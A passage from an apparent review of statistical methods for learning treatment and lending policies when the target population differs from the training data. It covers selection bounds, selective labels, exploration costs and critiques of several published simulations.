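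Proposition 1 corrects for this by reweighting the participants. Half of the target population enters the trial, so frail people get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and robust people get 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, which makes the weighted average −0.5. But the team would need to know the entry probabilities, because the data would be identical if 90% of the target population were robust and everyone were equally likely to enroll. In that case, treating everyone would be right.

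Hatt and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how strong the selection can be. The odds of entry are the chance of entering divided by the chance of not entering. In their model, the odds for people with any given record differ from the odds for the whole population by at most a factor of Γ (the Greek letter gamma). If Γ = 1, everyone is equally likely to enter. Writing s for P(S = 1), the assumption keeps every weight between

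l = s + (1 − s)/Γ and u = s + (1 − s)Γ

To find a policy's worst-case value, the analyst sorts the records by outcome under that policy, gives weight u to the lowest outcomes and l to the rest, and takes the weighted average. The analyst then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value.

In the example, s = 0.5, so u is Γ times l. The frail tenth of the trial contributes −0.2u to the weighted sum for treating everyone, and the robust nine-tenths contribute 0.9l. Treating nobody gives 0 whatever the weights are. Treating everyone is therefore better in the worst case only if 0.9l exceeds 0.2u, so the recommendation changes to treating nobody once Γ exceeds 4.5. The true selection has Γ = 9, because the odds of entering the trial are even overall but 9 to 1 for robust people and 1 to 9 for frail people. A team that allowed for Γ = 3 would still recommend the harmful treatment, while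 a team that allowed for Γ = 9 would calculate a worst-case value of −0.5, which is also the true value, and reject it.

The value of Γ at which the recommendation reverses depends on whether the analyst requires the weights to average 1, as true density ratios always do, before looking for the worst case. Without this requirement, the worst-case weights at Γ = 4.5 average only 0.825, and rescaling them to average 1 afterward raises the weight on frail people from 2.75, its supposed maximum, to 3.33. With the requirement, the recommendation reverses at about Γ = 5.67.

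How the analyst scores each record matters more. The calculation above uses individual outcomes, so the worst case can give more weight to people who did badly. An outcome model fitted without knowledge of frailty predicts 0.7 for every treated person, so reweighting does not change the average prediction. Hatt and colleagues allow scores from an outcome model alone, but these scores do not protect against selection among people with the same covariates.

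The analyst also has to choose Γ. Hatt and colleagues suggest relying on clinicians' knowledge or on a covariate whose distribution in the target population is available, such as age. In the second approach, the analyst estimates how entry varies with age and uses the largest odds ratio as Γ. This gives a sense of scale, but selection on age may be much weaker than selection on unrecorded factors. If frail and robust people had the same age distribution, the procedure would give Γ = 1 and no protection against selection on frailty.

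The suggestion to set P(S = 1) to about one half for a randomized study is hard to justify. Randomization determines who gets the treatment, not what share of the target population joins the study. Suppose the trial enrolled one person in a thousand, with frail people still a ninth as likely to enroll as robust people. The trial population would have the same makeup, but the recommendation would reverse at about Γ = 2.1 and the true Γ would be about 5. A value of Γ therefore means little unless we know what share of people enroll.

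### Limiting only the unrecorded part of selection

Lei and colleagues let entry depend on recorded covariates in any way at all. They limit only how much it varies among people with the same covariates:

1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | x, y₀, y₁) / P(S = 1 | x) ≤ Γ

where y₀ and y₁ are the person's potential outcomes. This Γ is a ratio of probabilities, so its values are not comparable with those of Hatt and colleagues. In the frail and robust example, the ratios are 0.1/0.5 = 1/5 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the true selection has Γ = 5 instead of 9.

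Because Lei and colleagues study unrestricted policies, the analyst needs no sample of target covariates, only a trial that includes every kind of person. In the worst case, the share 1/(Γ + 1) of people with the lowest outcomes gets weight Γ and everyone else gets weight 1/Γ, which makes the average weight exactly 1. The policy with the best worst-case outcome treats people with covariates x if

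τ(x) ≥ (1 − 1/Γ) · [C₁(x) − C₀(x)]

C₁(x) is the average outcome of treated people after leaving out the lowest 1/(Γ + 1) of their outcomes, and C₀(x) is the corresponding average for untreated people. In the example, leaving out the lowest treated outcomes removes all the frail people if Γ is below 9, so C₁ = 1 and C₀ = 0. The rule recommends treatment if 0.7 ≥ 1 − 1/Γ, which holds for Γ up to about 3.33.

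Allowing for selection can also mean treating more people. If a treatment prevents very bad outcomes but slightly worsens good ones, the right-hand side can be negative. The rule then treats some people for whom the average effect in the trial was slightly harmful.

Lei and colleagues also derive the best policies for two other objectives, and in the example the three objectives lead to different decisions. With Γ at its true value of 5, the trial data are consistent with any average effect from −0.5 to 0.94.

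- Maximizing the worst-case outcome means not treating.
- Maximizing the worst-case gain over current practice means keeping current practice, whether that is to treat or not, because neither change is certain to help.
- Minimizing the largest possible regret means treating, because treating wrongly costs at most 0.5 and withholding treatment wrongly costs up to 0.94.

The true effect is at the bottom of the range, so the choice that minimizes the largest possible regret turns out badly here. Lei and colleagues consider optimizing for the worst-case outcome too pessimistic for many purposes, but a clinic could not determine from the trial data which objective would serve it best.

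### Outcomes that an earlier decision hid

In lending, bail and diagnosis, outcomes are often missing because of what someone decided about the person. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Machine-learning researchers call recorded outcomes "labels", so they call this problem "selective labels". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical statisticians have long studied a version of it called verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they chose to examine further.

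In one respect, analysts have better information with selective labels than with trial enrollment. A bank usually keeps the applications of people it rejected, so the analyst can see how approval varied with the recorded covariates. But the people who made the decisions often knew things they didn't record. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that a loan also requires the applicant to accept the terms. Repayment records therefore also reflect applicants' private information.

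Suppose a loan officer approves 60% of a group of applicants with identical recorded covariates, and 90% of those approved repay. The bank breaks even if 80% of borrowers repay. A model that uses only the recorded covariates gives every applicant in the group the same prediction, so it must approve or reject them all. Whether approving them all would be profitable depends on how many of the rejected 40% would have repaid, which nobody observed.

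#### If outcomes are missing at random

The simplest assumption is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that the earlier decision was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same covariates. The rejected applicants would then also have repaid 90% of the time, and the bank should approve everyone of this kind. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that this assumption and overlap are enough to calculate an algorithm's errors exactly from the distribution of the data. The analyst divides each observed outcome by the probability of observing it, as in inverse-propensity weighting.

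The assumption holds if the earlier decisions were random among people with the same covariates. Liu, Molinari and Velez warn that it may fail if decision-makers used "soft information", such as impressions from an interview. An officer who rejects 40% of applicants with identical records presumably chooses them for reasons that aren't in the records.

An automated cutoff uses only recorded covariates, so outcomes are missing at random given those covariates. But nobody below the cutoff is approved, so there is no overlap between the covariates of approved and rejected applicants.

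#### If several people made the decisions

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing information. Suppose the bank randomly assigns applicants to either the strict officer described above or a lenient one. The lenient officer approves 90% of applicants, and 80% of those approved repay. If neither officer had used unrecorded information, their borrowers would have repaid at the same rate. With enough loans to rule out chance, the gap between the strict officer's 90% repayment rate and the lenient officer's 80% shows that outcomes are not missing at random.

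The lenient officer's records show that 72% of applicants were approved and repaid, and 10% were rejected, so between 72% and 82% would have repaid if everyone had received a loan. The strict officer's records give a range of 54% to 94%. Both officers saw the same mix of applicants, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 72% to 82%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) proves that combining the ranges in this way uses all the information in such records. Most of the combined range is below the break-even rate of 80%, which leans against approving everyone, but the true rate could still be above 80%.

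Finding the exact rate takes a further assumption. For applicants with the same covariates, the difference between the officers' chances of approving an applicant must be unrelated to that applicant's chance of repaying. The repayment rate would then equal the difference in the share approved and repaid, divided by the difference in approval rates:

(0.72 − 0.54) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 60%

But the rate cannot be below 72%, so the assumption must be false here. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict officer would approve, 60% is the repayment rate of the additional borrowers, who are riskier than the average applicant. The assumption would be true if the lenient officer raised every applicant's chance of approval by the same amount.

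Chen and colleagues consider the exact method's assumption too strong for many applications. They tested the exact method and the method based on ranges on 10,459 home-loan records, simulating ten loan officers and hiding the outcomes of the loans these officers rejected. The method based on ranges classified applicants more accurately, even when the exact method's assumption was true. They suggest this is because the ratio is difficult to estimate.

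#### If there is only one decision-maker

Without such differences to exploit, an analyst can assume a limit on how much the missing outcomes differ from the observed ones. Rambachan and colleagues develop a general method based on this idea. If the strict officer's approved applicants repaid at a rate of 90% and the rejected applicants' rate would have been lower by δ, the overall rate would be 0.9 − 0.4δ, which reaches the break-even rate of 80% at δ = 0.25. The bank can then ask whether the rejected applicants could plausibly have repaid at a rate as low as 65%. Other information, such as whether rejected applicants defaulted on credit from other lenders, can narrow the range of plausible rates.

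Some comparisons can be settled without any assumption about why outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez ask whether another algorithm could make fewer errors than the current one in each of two groups, without widening the gap between the groups' approval rates. The records are consistent with any repayment rate from 0% to 100% among the rejected applicants, but it is enough to check the case in which the current algorithm would have been right about everyone whose outcome is missing. If another algorithm makes fewer errors in both groups in that case, it makes fewer errors in both groups whatever the missing outcomes are.

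Suppose the current algorithm rejects every applicant like those in the example, and the only records come from the strict officer. Of every 100 applicants, 54 repaid, 6 defaulted and 40 have no recorded outcome. Even if all 40 would have defaulted, rejecting everyone would be wrong 54 times and approving everyone 46 times, so approving everyone makes fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes are.

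This result treats a default and a missed good loan as equally bad. If the bank breaks even when 80% of loans are repaid, a default costs it four times as much as a repaid loan earns, and the same records do not show whether to approve. The theorem also requires the data to include both good and bad outcomes for every kind of person, so it does not apply to applicants whom an automated cutoff has always rejected.

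### When a policy selects its own training data

Once a bank starts using a learned policy, the policy determines whose outcomes the bank sees next. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows that each kind of person appears in the new data in proportion to their share of the population multiplied by their chance of acceptance. If the policy accepts only people above a cutoff, those below it never appear in the new data.

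Retraining on these data can preserve a mistake indefinitely. Suppose the cutoff excludes a group that would be profitable to accept. A new rule that excludes the group scores the same on the bank's data as one that accepts it, because the data contain no outcomes for the group. Kilbertus and colleagues use this tie to prove that the rule with the highest score can be worse than the best available one. The bank might still choose the better rule by luck, or because its model extrapolates well, but the two rules would still score the same if it collected more data with the same cutoff.

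Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, for example because loan applicants alter their finances to win approval. Earlier work had shown that repeatedly retraining a lending model can settle on a stable model if the population does not react too strongly and the bank sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can go wrong when the bank sees only the outcomes of people it accepts, even if the population does not react at all.

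In one example, every applicant would repay a loan. The only covariate, x, is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model's score is θx, where θ ranges from 0 to some maximum B, and the bank approves applicants whose score is at least 0. If θ starts above 0, the bank approves only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their outcomes raises θ to B, and the bank keeps rejecting the other 90%. If the bank had trained on every applicant's outcome, it would have set θ to 0 and approved everyone.

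The error is arbitrarily large in the sense that the two values of θ differ by B, which can be any size. The bank's decisions, however, are the same for every positive θ. The model is also unusually crude because it cannot predict repayment for both kinds of applicant at once. A model with a constant term could, but the outcomes of accepted applicants would give the bank no reason to prefer that prediction.

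Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining on the actual outcomes of accepted applicants and on pessimistic assumptions about rejected ones. They limit the pessimism by assuming that the chance of repayment changes only gradually with the covariates, so applicants just below the cutoff must resemble those just above it. They prove a limit on how far the model can then be from the stable model that the bank would reach if it saw every outcome. The limit is larger when the bank rejects more applicants or knows less about them. In a simulation of 400 rounds of lending, the average range of possible repayment rates for rejected applicants narrowed to 8 percentage points.

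In their main simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues gave the method the true limit on how quickly repayment rates change. A bank that uses a cutoff cannot learn this limit from accepted applicants, because rates could change faster below the cutoff. When the researchers estimated the limit instead, they used a small set of randomly accepted applicants.

### What it costs to explore

Exploration means accepting some people to learn about them. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend policies that give every kind of person some chance of acceptance. This ensures overlap, and outcomes are also missing at random because the policy itself makes the random choice.

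Exploration requires a policy to make some decisions that look wrong at the time. Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that, under their assumptions, a policy that randomizes decisions for more than a negligible share of people is never on the frontier of accuracy and fairness. If the bank already knew the outcomes, it could improve on that policy with one that doesn't randomize.

Lending to an excluded group to learn its repayment rate can still be worth the cost. Suppose a bank has never lent to a certain kind of applicant and thinks their repayment rate is equally likely to be 95% or 55%. A repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default loses 0.8. At the average rate of 75%, each loan loses 0.05, so a bank that considers only its next loan will never lend to them. If 20 loans are enough to learn the true rate, the expected cost of learning it is 20 × 0.05 = 1. There is a 50% chance that the rate is 95%,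 in which case each later loan earns 0.15, so the expected gain is 0.075 per later applicant. The expected gain exceeds the cost if there are at least 14 later applicants.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) solves this kind of problem for applicants the bank cannot tell apart. Unlike Kilbertus and colleagues, Wei counts the losses the bank makes while learning. If the bank values later profits less than earlier ones, its best policy at first is to approve applicants even when their estimated repayment rate is somewhat below break-even. The cutoff rises toward the break-even rate as evidence accumulates. If the estimate falls to the cutoff or below, the bank stops lending to the group for good.

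This policy needs no randomization, but an unlucky run of defaults can make the bank permanently stop lending to a group that would have been profitable, because it stops learning about the group once it stops lending. Wei, by contrast, concludes that a bank should always keep some chance of acceptance if it maximizes average profit over an endless series of applicants and gives later profits full weight. The cost of any single loan is negligible in an infinite average. Real lenders discount future profits, so they can have a financial reason to stop exploring sooner than is good for applicants.

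The bank's profits also do not reflect the harm exploration can do to the people involved. If the true repayment rate is 55%, about nine of the 20 test borrowers default, which can damage their credit records. In bail decisions, exploration means releasing some defendants whom the policy would otherwise detain.

Institutions can reduce these costs by choosing carefully which outcomes to reveal. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks missing outcomes by how much each would reduce uncertainty about the risk of severe losses, per unit of cost. For insurers looking for fraud, exploration is relatively cheap because a wasted investigation uses mainly staff time. Insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, but *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this can teach them the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with more suspicious claims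 more likely to be chosen, and in its simulations this strategy led to the right signs over time. Comparing the two strategies on real claims would require investigating a random sample.

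## Simulated shifts and the correction methods they test

Simulation is the only design in which researchers know a policy's exact value in the target population, because they generate both potential outcomes for every person. In semi-synthetic tests, the covariates come from real records or imitate them, but researchers invent the treatment effects.

The researchers also choose how the populations differ, which methods to compare and how to score them. If they publish their formulas, a reader can calculate how well a simple policy, such as treating everyone, would have performed. Papers often leave out this comparison, though including it changes how some of their results look.

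### Reweighting with covariates from the target population

An analyst with covariates from a sample of the target population can estimate the density ratio and correct for covariate shift directly. Uehara, Kato and Yasui showed how to do this for policy learning in 2020, and Liu and colleagues developed their own version in 2025.

Their method pools the two samples and fits a model of s(x), the probability that a pooled record with covariates x comes from the training sample. Each training record then gets the weight (1 − s(x))/s(x). Suppose the analyst pools 1,000 training records, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, with 1,000 target records, 400 from A and 600 from B. Then s is 100/700 for group B, which gives a weight of 6, and 900/1,300 for group A, which gives a weight of 0.44. These weights are the density ratios calculated earlier for the same two groups.

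The analyst also fits outcome models m₁ and m₀ and a model of who received treatment in the training data. The estimated value of a policy π in the target population is

(1/n₀) × { sum over target records of π(Xᵢ)m₁(Xᵢ) + (1 − π(Xᵢ))m₀(Xᵢ)
+ sum over training records of [(1 − s(Xᵢ))/s(Xᵢ)] · wᵢ · (Yᵢ − prediction for the recorded action) }

where n₀ is the number of target records and wᵢ is the inverse-propensity weight. The sum over target records predicts their outcomes under the policy, and the sum over training records corrects the predictions using errors that the analyst can observe. A search over policies then finds the one with the highest estimate.

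The estimate is right if either the outcome models or both sets of weights are right. When the models and weights are all slightly wrong, the error in the estimate depends on the product of their errors. For example, if the model's predictions for treated members of group B are 2 points too low and those members' weights are 10% too small, the correction recovers 1.8 of the 2 points, which leaves an error of 0.2.

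Liu and colleagues tested the method on 512 simulated training records and 2,048 people in the target population. The three covariates averaged 10, 3 and 7 in the training population and 9, 4 and 6 in the target population, where they had twice the variance. The table gives averages over 50 runs. For a fixed rule, the policy error is the share of people for whom the policy does not make the best possible choice.

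| Estimate used to choose the policy | Regret | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome models only | 40.62 | 0.45 |
| Weights only | 18.69 | 0.33 |
| Doubly robust | 5.49 | 0.09 |

The average outcome under the weights-only method's policies also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 29.38, compared with 0.85 for the doubly robust method.

However, the published formulas imply that treatment helps roughly nine in ten people in this target population. Treating everyone would have a regret of about 6, nearly as low as the doubly robust policy's and far lower than the others'. Treatment helps an even larger share of the training population, so an analyst who ignored the shift could easily have chosen to treat everyone. All three methods in the comparison use the target covariates, so none of them ignores the shift. The comparison shows that the doubly robust method was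 the most reliable of the three corrections, but not that ignoring the shift would have done any harm.

Another test used real covariates from 1,994 US communities, with New Jersey as the training population and the other states as the target. The regrets were 13.18, 10.95 and 0.45, in the same order as in the table. Liu and colleagues simulated the treatments and outcomes, although they call this a real-world dataset. As in the first test, they included no uncorrected policy.

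### Training for the worst case

Without a sample from the target population, an analyst cannot calculate the weights. Worst-case training, also known as distributionally robust optimization, instead considers every population within some distance of the training population and picks the policy that does best in its least favorable one. Mandal's *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, the most recent of these methods, solves

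maximize over π: the minimum, over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ, of E_Q[(2π(X) − 1) · τ(X)]

P is the covariate distribution in the training population, and Q is a possible one in the target population. The conditional effect τ is the same in every allowed population, so the method guards against covariate shift only. The set of allowed populations is called a ball, and ρ is its radius.

The distance D is an f-divergence, which is the average of a convex function f of the density ratio R, with f(1) = 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(R) = R log R, and the chi-squared divergence uses f(R) = ½(R − 1)². Mandal also uses a conditional value at risk (CVaR) limit, which caps R at 1/α.

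The same radius allows different amounts of population shift under different measures. In the two-group example, group B makes up 10% of the training population, and treatment adds 2 points for group A and subtracts 3 for group B. Treating everyone becomes harmful on average once group B exceeds 40% of the population. The table applies the settings from Mandal's experiments to this example.

| Limit on the shift | Largest allowed share of group B | Worst-case gain from treating everyone |
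|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, ρ = 0.4 | 45% | −0.2 |
| Chi-squared divergence, ρ = 0.4 | 37% | 0.2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.3 | 33% | 0.3 |

Only the KL ball includes populations in which treating everyone does harm. None of the three includes the target population from the original example, which is 60% group B and has a KL divergence of 0.75 from the training population.

The recommendation also depends on what the analyst compares each policy with. The factor 2π(X) − 1 is 1 for people the policy treats and −1 for those it doesn't, so Mandal's objective is a policy's value minus the value of its exact opposite. In a single population, this ranks policies in the same order as their gain over treating nobody, but the worst-case rankings can differ. Under the KL limit, group B's share can be anything from 0 to 45%. Treating nobody scores −2 under Mandal's objective, because its least favorable population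 has no group B and treating everyone there would gain 2 points. Treating everyone scores −0.2, so it ranks higher. Measured by worst-case gain over treating nobody, treating everyone still scores −0.2, but treating nobody scores 0 and ranks higher. Mandal notes that the method can use the gain over treating nobody instead, so a clinic has to choose which comparison defines "robust".

The algorithm splits the records into three parts. It fits outcome models on one part and a model of the recorded treatment decisions on another, in both cases choosing the model with the smallest worst-case error. For each person in the remaining part, it calculates a doubly robust estimate of the treatment effect. It then searches for the policy with the highest worst-case average.

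The policies in the experiments are decision trees with at most two levels of questions. In each round, the search fits a tree to the weighted records, then moves weight toward the people for whom the trees so far do badly. After ten rounds, it keeps the tree with the best worst-case score.

Mandal proves a bound on the shortfall from the best worst-case policy. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, if the outcome and treatment models improve fast enough. It grows with the amount of protection. For CVaR, its main term is proportional to 1/α, so at α = 0.3 reaching a given bound takes about eleven times as many records as with no protection.

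### A welfare program with the effect reversed

Mandal tested the algorithm on simulated data modeled on GAIN, a California program that assigned welfare recipients to job-training services. The original records cannot be redistributed, so the simulation generates people whose age, education, earnings, sex and marital status resemble those in six counties. The outcome is whether a person finds work. The training data contain 400 simulated people from each of Riverside, San Diego and Tulare counties, and the test data contain 1,500 from each of Alameda, Butte and Los Angeles.

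The treatment effect in each county depends mainly on education. In Riverside, for example, it is

0.10 + 0.12e + 0.005e²

plus a small term for age, where e is a person's years of education above the county average. In Alameda it is 0.05 − 0.10e − 0.005e², again with a small age term. More educated people therefore benefit most in the training counties and are harmed in the test counties. The published coefficients imply roughly the following changes in the employment rate, in percentage points, compared with treating nobody.

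| Policy | Riverside (training) | Alameda (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | +12 | +3 |
| Treat people with more than 11 years of education | +16 | −4 |
| Treat people with less than 12.7 years of education | −2 | +10 |

A rule that is close to ideal for Riverside and the best rule for Alameda each do harm in the other county. This is conditional shift, because people with the same covariates respond differently in the two counties. Mandal's method allows only the mix of covariates to change. Every population in its ball keeps the effects found in the training counties, so the method does not account for the reversal.

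Mandal reports that the CVaR version nonetheless did significantly better than ordinary training in test counties including Alameda and Butte. The KL and CVaR versions also did better in the training counties, where there was no shift. Ordinary training directly optimizes the average in the training population, so no other method could beat it there with unlimited records and an exact search. The advantage must therefore come from how the methods handle 1,200 records and an approximate search, and some of the advantage in the test counties may have the same source. A method that personalized less would also look better in Alameda, as the first two rows of the table show.

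In this simulation, worst-case training helped even though the shift was not the kind it was designed for, but it did so for reasons its theory does not cover. A further test, with different mixes of people but the same effects in every county, would be needed to show whether the method provides the protection its theory describes.

### Selection tied to who benefits

The simulation by Hatt and colleagues matches their method more closely. As in real trials, entry into the training data depends partly on things that nobody records. Their formulas imply that the treatment helps about 15% of the target population. Someone the treatment helps has a 97.5% chance of entering the training data, and someone it harms has a 2.5% chance, so about 87% of the people in the training data benefit. The size of the benefit depends on five recorded covariates and one unrecorded trait that half of the population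 has.

Hatt and colleagues chose policies by their worst-case value, using settings from 1 to 10 for Γ, the limit on the strength of selection. At Γ = 1, the method is the same as ordinary policy learning. Larger settings reduced regret in the target population whichever of the three standard estimates the method started from. Regret was lowest at Γ = 8, at up to 40% below that of ordinary policies.

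The shift in this simulation happens to favor policies that treat few people. By the published formulas, treating nobody would score only about 0.1 points per person below the best policy based on the recorded covariates, while treating everyone would score about 3.6 points below it. Ordinary methods learn from data in which most people benefit, so almost any adjustment that led them to treat fewer people would have helped. A researcher could test whether worst-case training also helps when an ordinary policy treats too few people by reversing the selection, so that the people who would benefit stay out of the trial.

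Hatt and colleagues describe 8 as the true value of Γ and take the low regret there as a sign that the method works as intended, but 8 is too small by their own definition. Γ has to cover people who are unusually likely to enter the data as well as those who are unusually unlikely to. About 17% of the simulated population enters, so the odds of entry are 0.2. People harmed by the treatment have about an eighth of those odds, which fits Γ = 8, but people helped by it have odds of 39, nearly 200 times those of the population. Some of the true weights therefore fall outside the range that Γ = 8 allows. The method's guarantee does not strictly apply, so the lower regret seen in this simulation does not follow from the theorem.

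Hatt and colleagues also applied the method to a real HIV trial, ACTG 175. They used 12 covariates and 1,056 patients who received zidovudine alone or with zalcitabine. The outcome was the fall in a patient's CD4 count over about 20 weeks, so lower values were better. Adding zalcitabine changed this outcome by an average of −8.97 in men and −1.39 in women. Women made up only 5.8% of patients in the study, much less than their share of Americans with HIV.

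As Γ increased, the learned policy gave the combination to fewer patients. Hatt and colleagues consider this reasonable because women are underrepresented in the trial and benefit less. But women still benefit on average, and if half of the target population were women, the combination would still improve the average outcome by about 5 cells. The smaller average benefit could mean that the combination harms some women, in which case treating fewer people might be right, but the averages do not show that it does. The estimate for women is also very imprecise. If 5.8% of the 1,056 patients were women, there were about 60 women, or 30 per treatment.

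The trial therefore shows only that the method treats fewer people, not that anyone in the target population would do better.

### Moving people across the line

Adjaho and Christensen measure shifts by how far outcomes and characteristics move, not by density ratios. Their radius ε equals the largest change in the average treatment effect that the set allows. They show that when only outcomes shift, the ranking of policies stays the same, so worst-case training adds nothing to ordinary training.

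The ranking can change when people's characteristics shift too. If a person gains δ from treatment and their characteristics are a distance h from the nearest point where the policy would not treat them, moving them there uses h of the allowed shift and lowers their outcome by δ. The least favorable shift therefore starts with the people for whom δ/h is largest. The same applies to untreated people whom treatment would harm. If δ/h is below 1 for everyone, lowering outcomes directly does more damage, and the ranking again stays the same.

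This is why the same rule was more fragile in one of Adjaho and Christensen's two invented populations than in the other. In both, the treatment helps people with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and harms everyone else, and its average effect is 0.25. When the people with the largest effects are far from the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, the best worst-case policy for small shifts moves the cutoff only from 0 to −0.314. When they are close to the line and ε exceeds 5/14 (about 0.36), the best worst-case policy among simple cutoffs is to treat everyone, including the people who are harmed in the data.

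Worst-case training leads to more treatment here, although it is often described as cautious. The calculation allows untreated outcomes to get worse as well, so at ε = 0.36 treating nobody has a worst-case value of −0.36, compared with −0.11 for treating everyone. A clinic that regards the untreated outcome as safe would prefer a different policy.

Unrecorded differences in how people respond to treatment also affect a policy's worst-case value. Suppose everyone with certain covariates gains 1 from a treatment, or instead that half of them gain 3 and half lose 1. The average gain and the policy's ordinary value are the same in both cases. But in the second case, a shift can move only the people who gain 3 into the untreated group, so the worst-case value is lower. No experiment can show which case holds, because that would require seeing both potential outcomes for the same person. Adjaho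 and Christensen derive upper and lower bounds on the worst-case value and show how further assumptions allow a single estimate instead.

The analyst also has to decide how to weigh a change in covariates against a change in outcomes. In the Kenyan business-training experiment, both are profits in shillings, so they can be compared directly. For other data, one suggested convention treats a change of one standard deviation in a covariate as equal to a change of one standard deviation in the untreated outcome. This convention affects the answer. If a ten-year change in age counted for half as much, the same radius would let twice as many people cross an age cutoff.

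Adjaho and Christensen recommend plotting the worst-case value of each candidate policy against ε to stress-test policies that an institution has already learned by ordinary methods. The plot can show, for example, that an elaborate rule beats treating everyone only if the population hardly changes. For the Kenyan program, the relevant part of the plot is around the shift of 50 shillings that they suggest.

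### Guarding only against conditional shift

Covariates from a target population are often easy to get, while outcomes are not. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts should correct for changes in the mix of people when they can measure them, and save worst-case reasoning for changes in how similar people respond. They say methods that guard against both at once can be "unnecessarily conservative".

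Their method keeps the covariates fixed and lets the distribution of outcomes for each kind of person move within a KL divergence of δ. It maximizes

E_P[ the minimum, over all Q with KL(Q(Y | X), P(Y | X)) ≤ δ, of E_Q(Y^π | X) ]

where Y^π is again the outcome under the policy. Normally distributed outcomes show what this does. If an action has average outcome m and standard deviation σ among people with the same covariates, its worst-case average is

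m − σ√(2δ)

With δ = 0.1, that is a penalty of about 0.45 standard deviations.

The formula can be used to calculate how much more pessimistic a joint set is. Suppose average outcomes under a policy are normally distributed across kinds of patients with a standard deviation of 3, and outcomes for patients of the same kind are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. The overall standard deviation is then 5. Guarding only against conditional shift lowers the policy's value by 4 × 0.45 ≈ 1.8. A joint set with the same radius lowers it by 5 × 0.45 ≈ 2.2, because it also includes populations with more of the patients who do badly under any policy. If the hospital's records show that its mix of patients has not changed, the extra reduction of 0.4 guards against a shift that did not occur.

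The penalty also depends on the action. Suppose one drug improves an outcome by 1.0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and another by 1.2 with a standard deviation of 2. At δ = 0.05 the worst-case values are 0.68 and 0.57, so the method chooses the drug with the smaller average benefit. This is sensible if the mix of patients may change, because the average benefit of a drug with varied responses depends more on who receives it, but less sensible if equipment or standards of care may change, since that could affect a drug with consistent results just as much.

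Wang and colleagues compared their method with one designed for joint shifts, which they adapted to the setting. They simulated data with five covariates, three actions and normally distributed outcomes. With 19,500 training records and δ = 0.1, the average worst-case value was 0.168 for their policies and 0.062 for those from the other method. At δ = 0.2, the values were 0.083 and 0.022.

These scores measure the same worst-case objective that the method maximizes, with the same radius. Wang and colleagues also ran a test closer to deployment, in which they drew shifted outcome distributions at random from the edge of the allowed set and recorded the lowest average outcome. With 19,500 records, their policies scored 0.217 and the rival's scored 0.202, so the advantage shrank from almost threefold to about 7%.

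The random shifts also did less damage than the theoretical worst case, which put the value of their policies at 0.168. Most shifts of a given size do not hit a policy's weakest point. Whether an institution should plan for the exact worst case or for a bad but ordinary shift depends on how serious a failure would be and whether anything is pushing the population in a harmful direction, such as people changing their behavior in response to the policy.

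Wang and colleagues tested their policies on real data from a French experiment that offered unemployed people intensive counseling from either a public agency or private firms. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months. They scored the policies by estimated worst-case value within the same experiment, so the test does not show how the policies perform in a second population.

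### Where the radius comes from

Most of these tests used the kind of shift the method was built to handle. Liu and colleagues changed only the covariates and supplied a sample from the target population. Wang and colleagues changed only the outcomes and used the same radius for training and scoring. Hatt and colleagues could see that Γ = 8 gave the lowest regret because they knew everyone's outcomes in the target population. The exception is Mandal's test with a reversed education effect, where the radius has no connection with the actual shift.

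An institution has to choose the radius before it sees any outcomes from the target population. A radius that is too small leaves the target population out of the set, while one that is too large makes the policy give up benefits to guard against populations that will never occur. The training records cannot show which radius is right, because they would be the same whatever the target population was. Mandal uses a radius of 0.4 throughout and leaves the choice as an open problem, but suggests that analysts might base it on a small sample from the target population or on the variation between sites in a larger study.

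Adjaho and Christensen propose setting ε from the gap in average outcomes without treatment between the experiment and the target population, where records often exist for people who were never offered the program. But treatment effects can change far more than untreated outcomes do. In the formulas used to simulate the GAIN data, employment without treatment is about 4 or 5 percentage points higher in Alameda than in Riverside. An analyst who set ε from that gap would allow the average effect to change by the same amount, but it falls by 9 points. For people equally far above or below their county's average education, the effect changes by about 35 points on average, which makes the Riverside rule harmful.

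An analyst can calculate how large a shift would overturn a conclusion, instead of choosing a radius in advance. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) does this for changes in the mix of people. Its example is the Oregon health insurance experiment, whose participants may differ in important ways from the people another state would insure. The more the effect varies between kinds of people, the smaller the change in the mix that could reverse the finding. Adjaho and Christensen use their worst-case values similarly, to find the largest ε at which a policy is still worth more than some minimum.

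In the two-group example, treating everyone stops helping on average when group B's share reaches 40%, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.31. The percentage is more useful to a clinic because the clinic can count its own patients. If 30% of them belong to group B, treating everyone gains 0.5 points on average, as long as the effects are the same as in the training population. If the effects are lower by more than 0.5 points for everyone, the policy does harm on average. The clinic can check group B's share from its patient list, but it needs outcomes from its own patients or from similar clinics to check the effects.

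## Randomized experiments repeated at several sites

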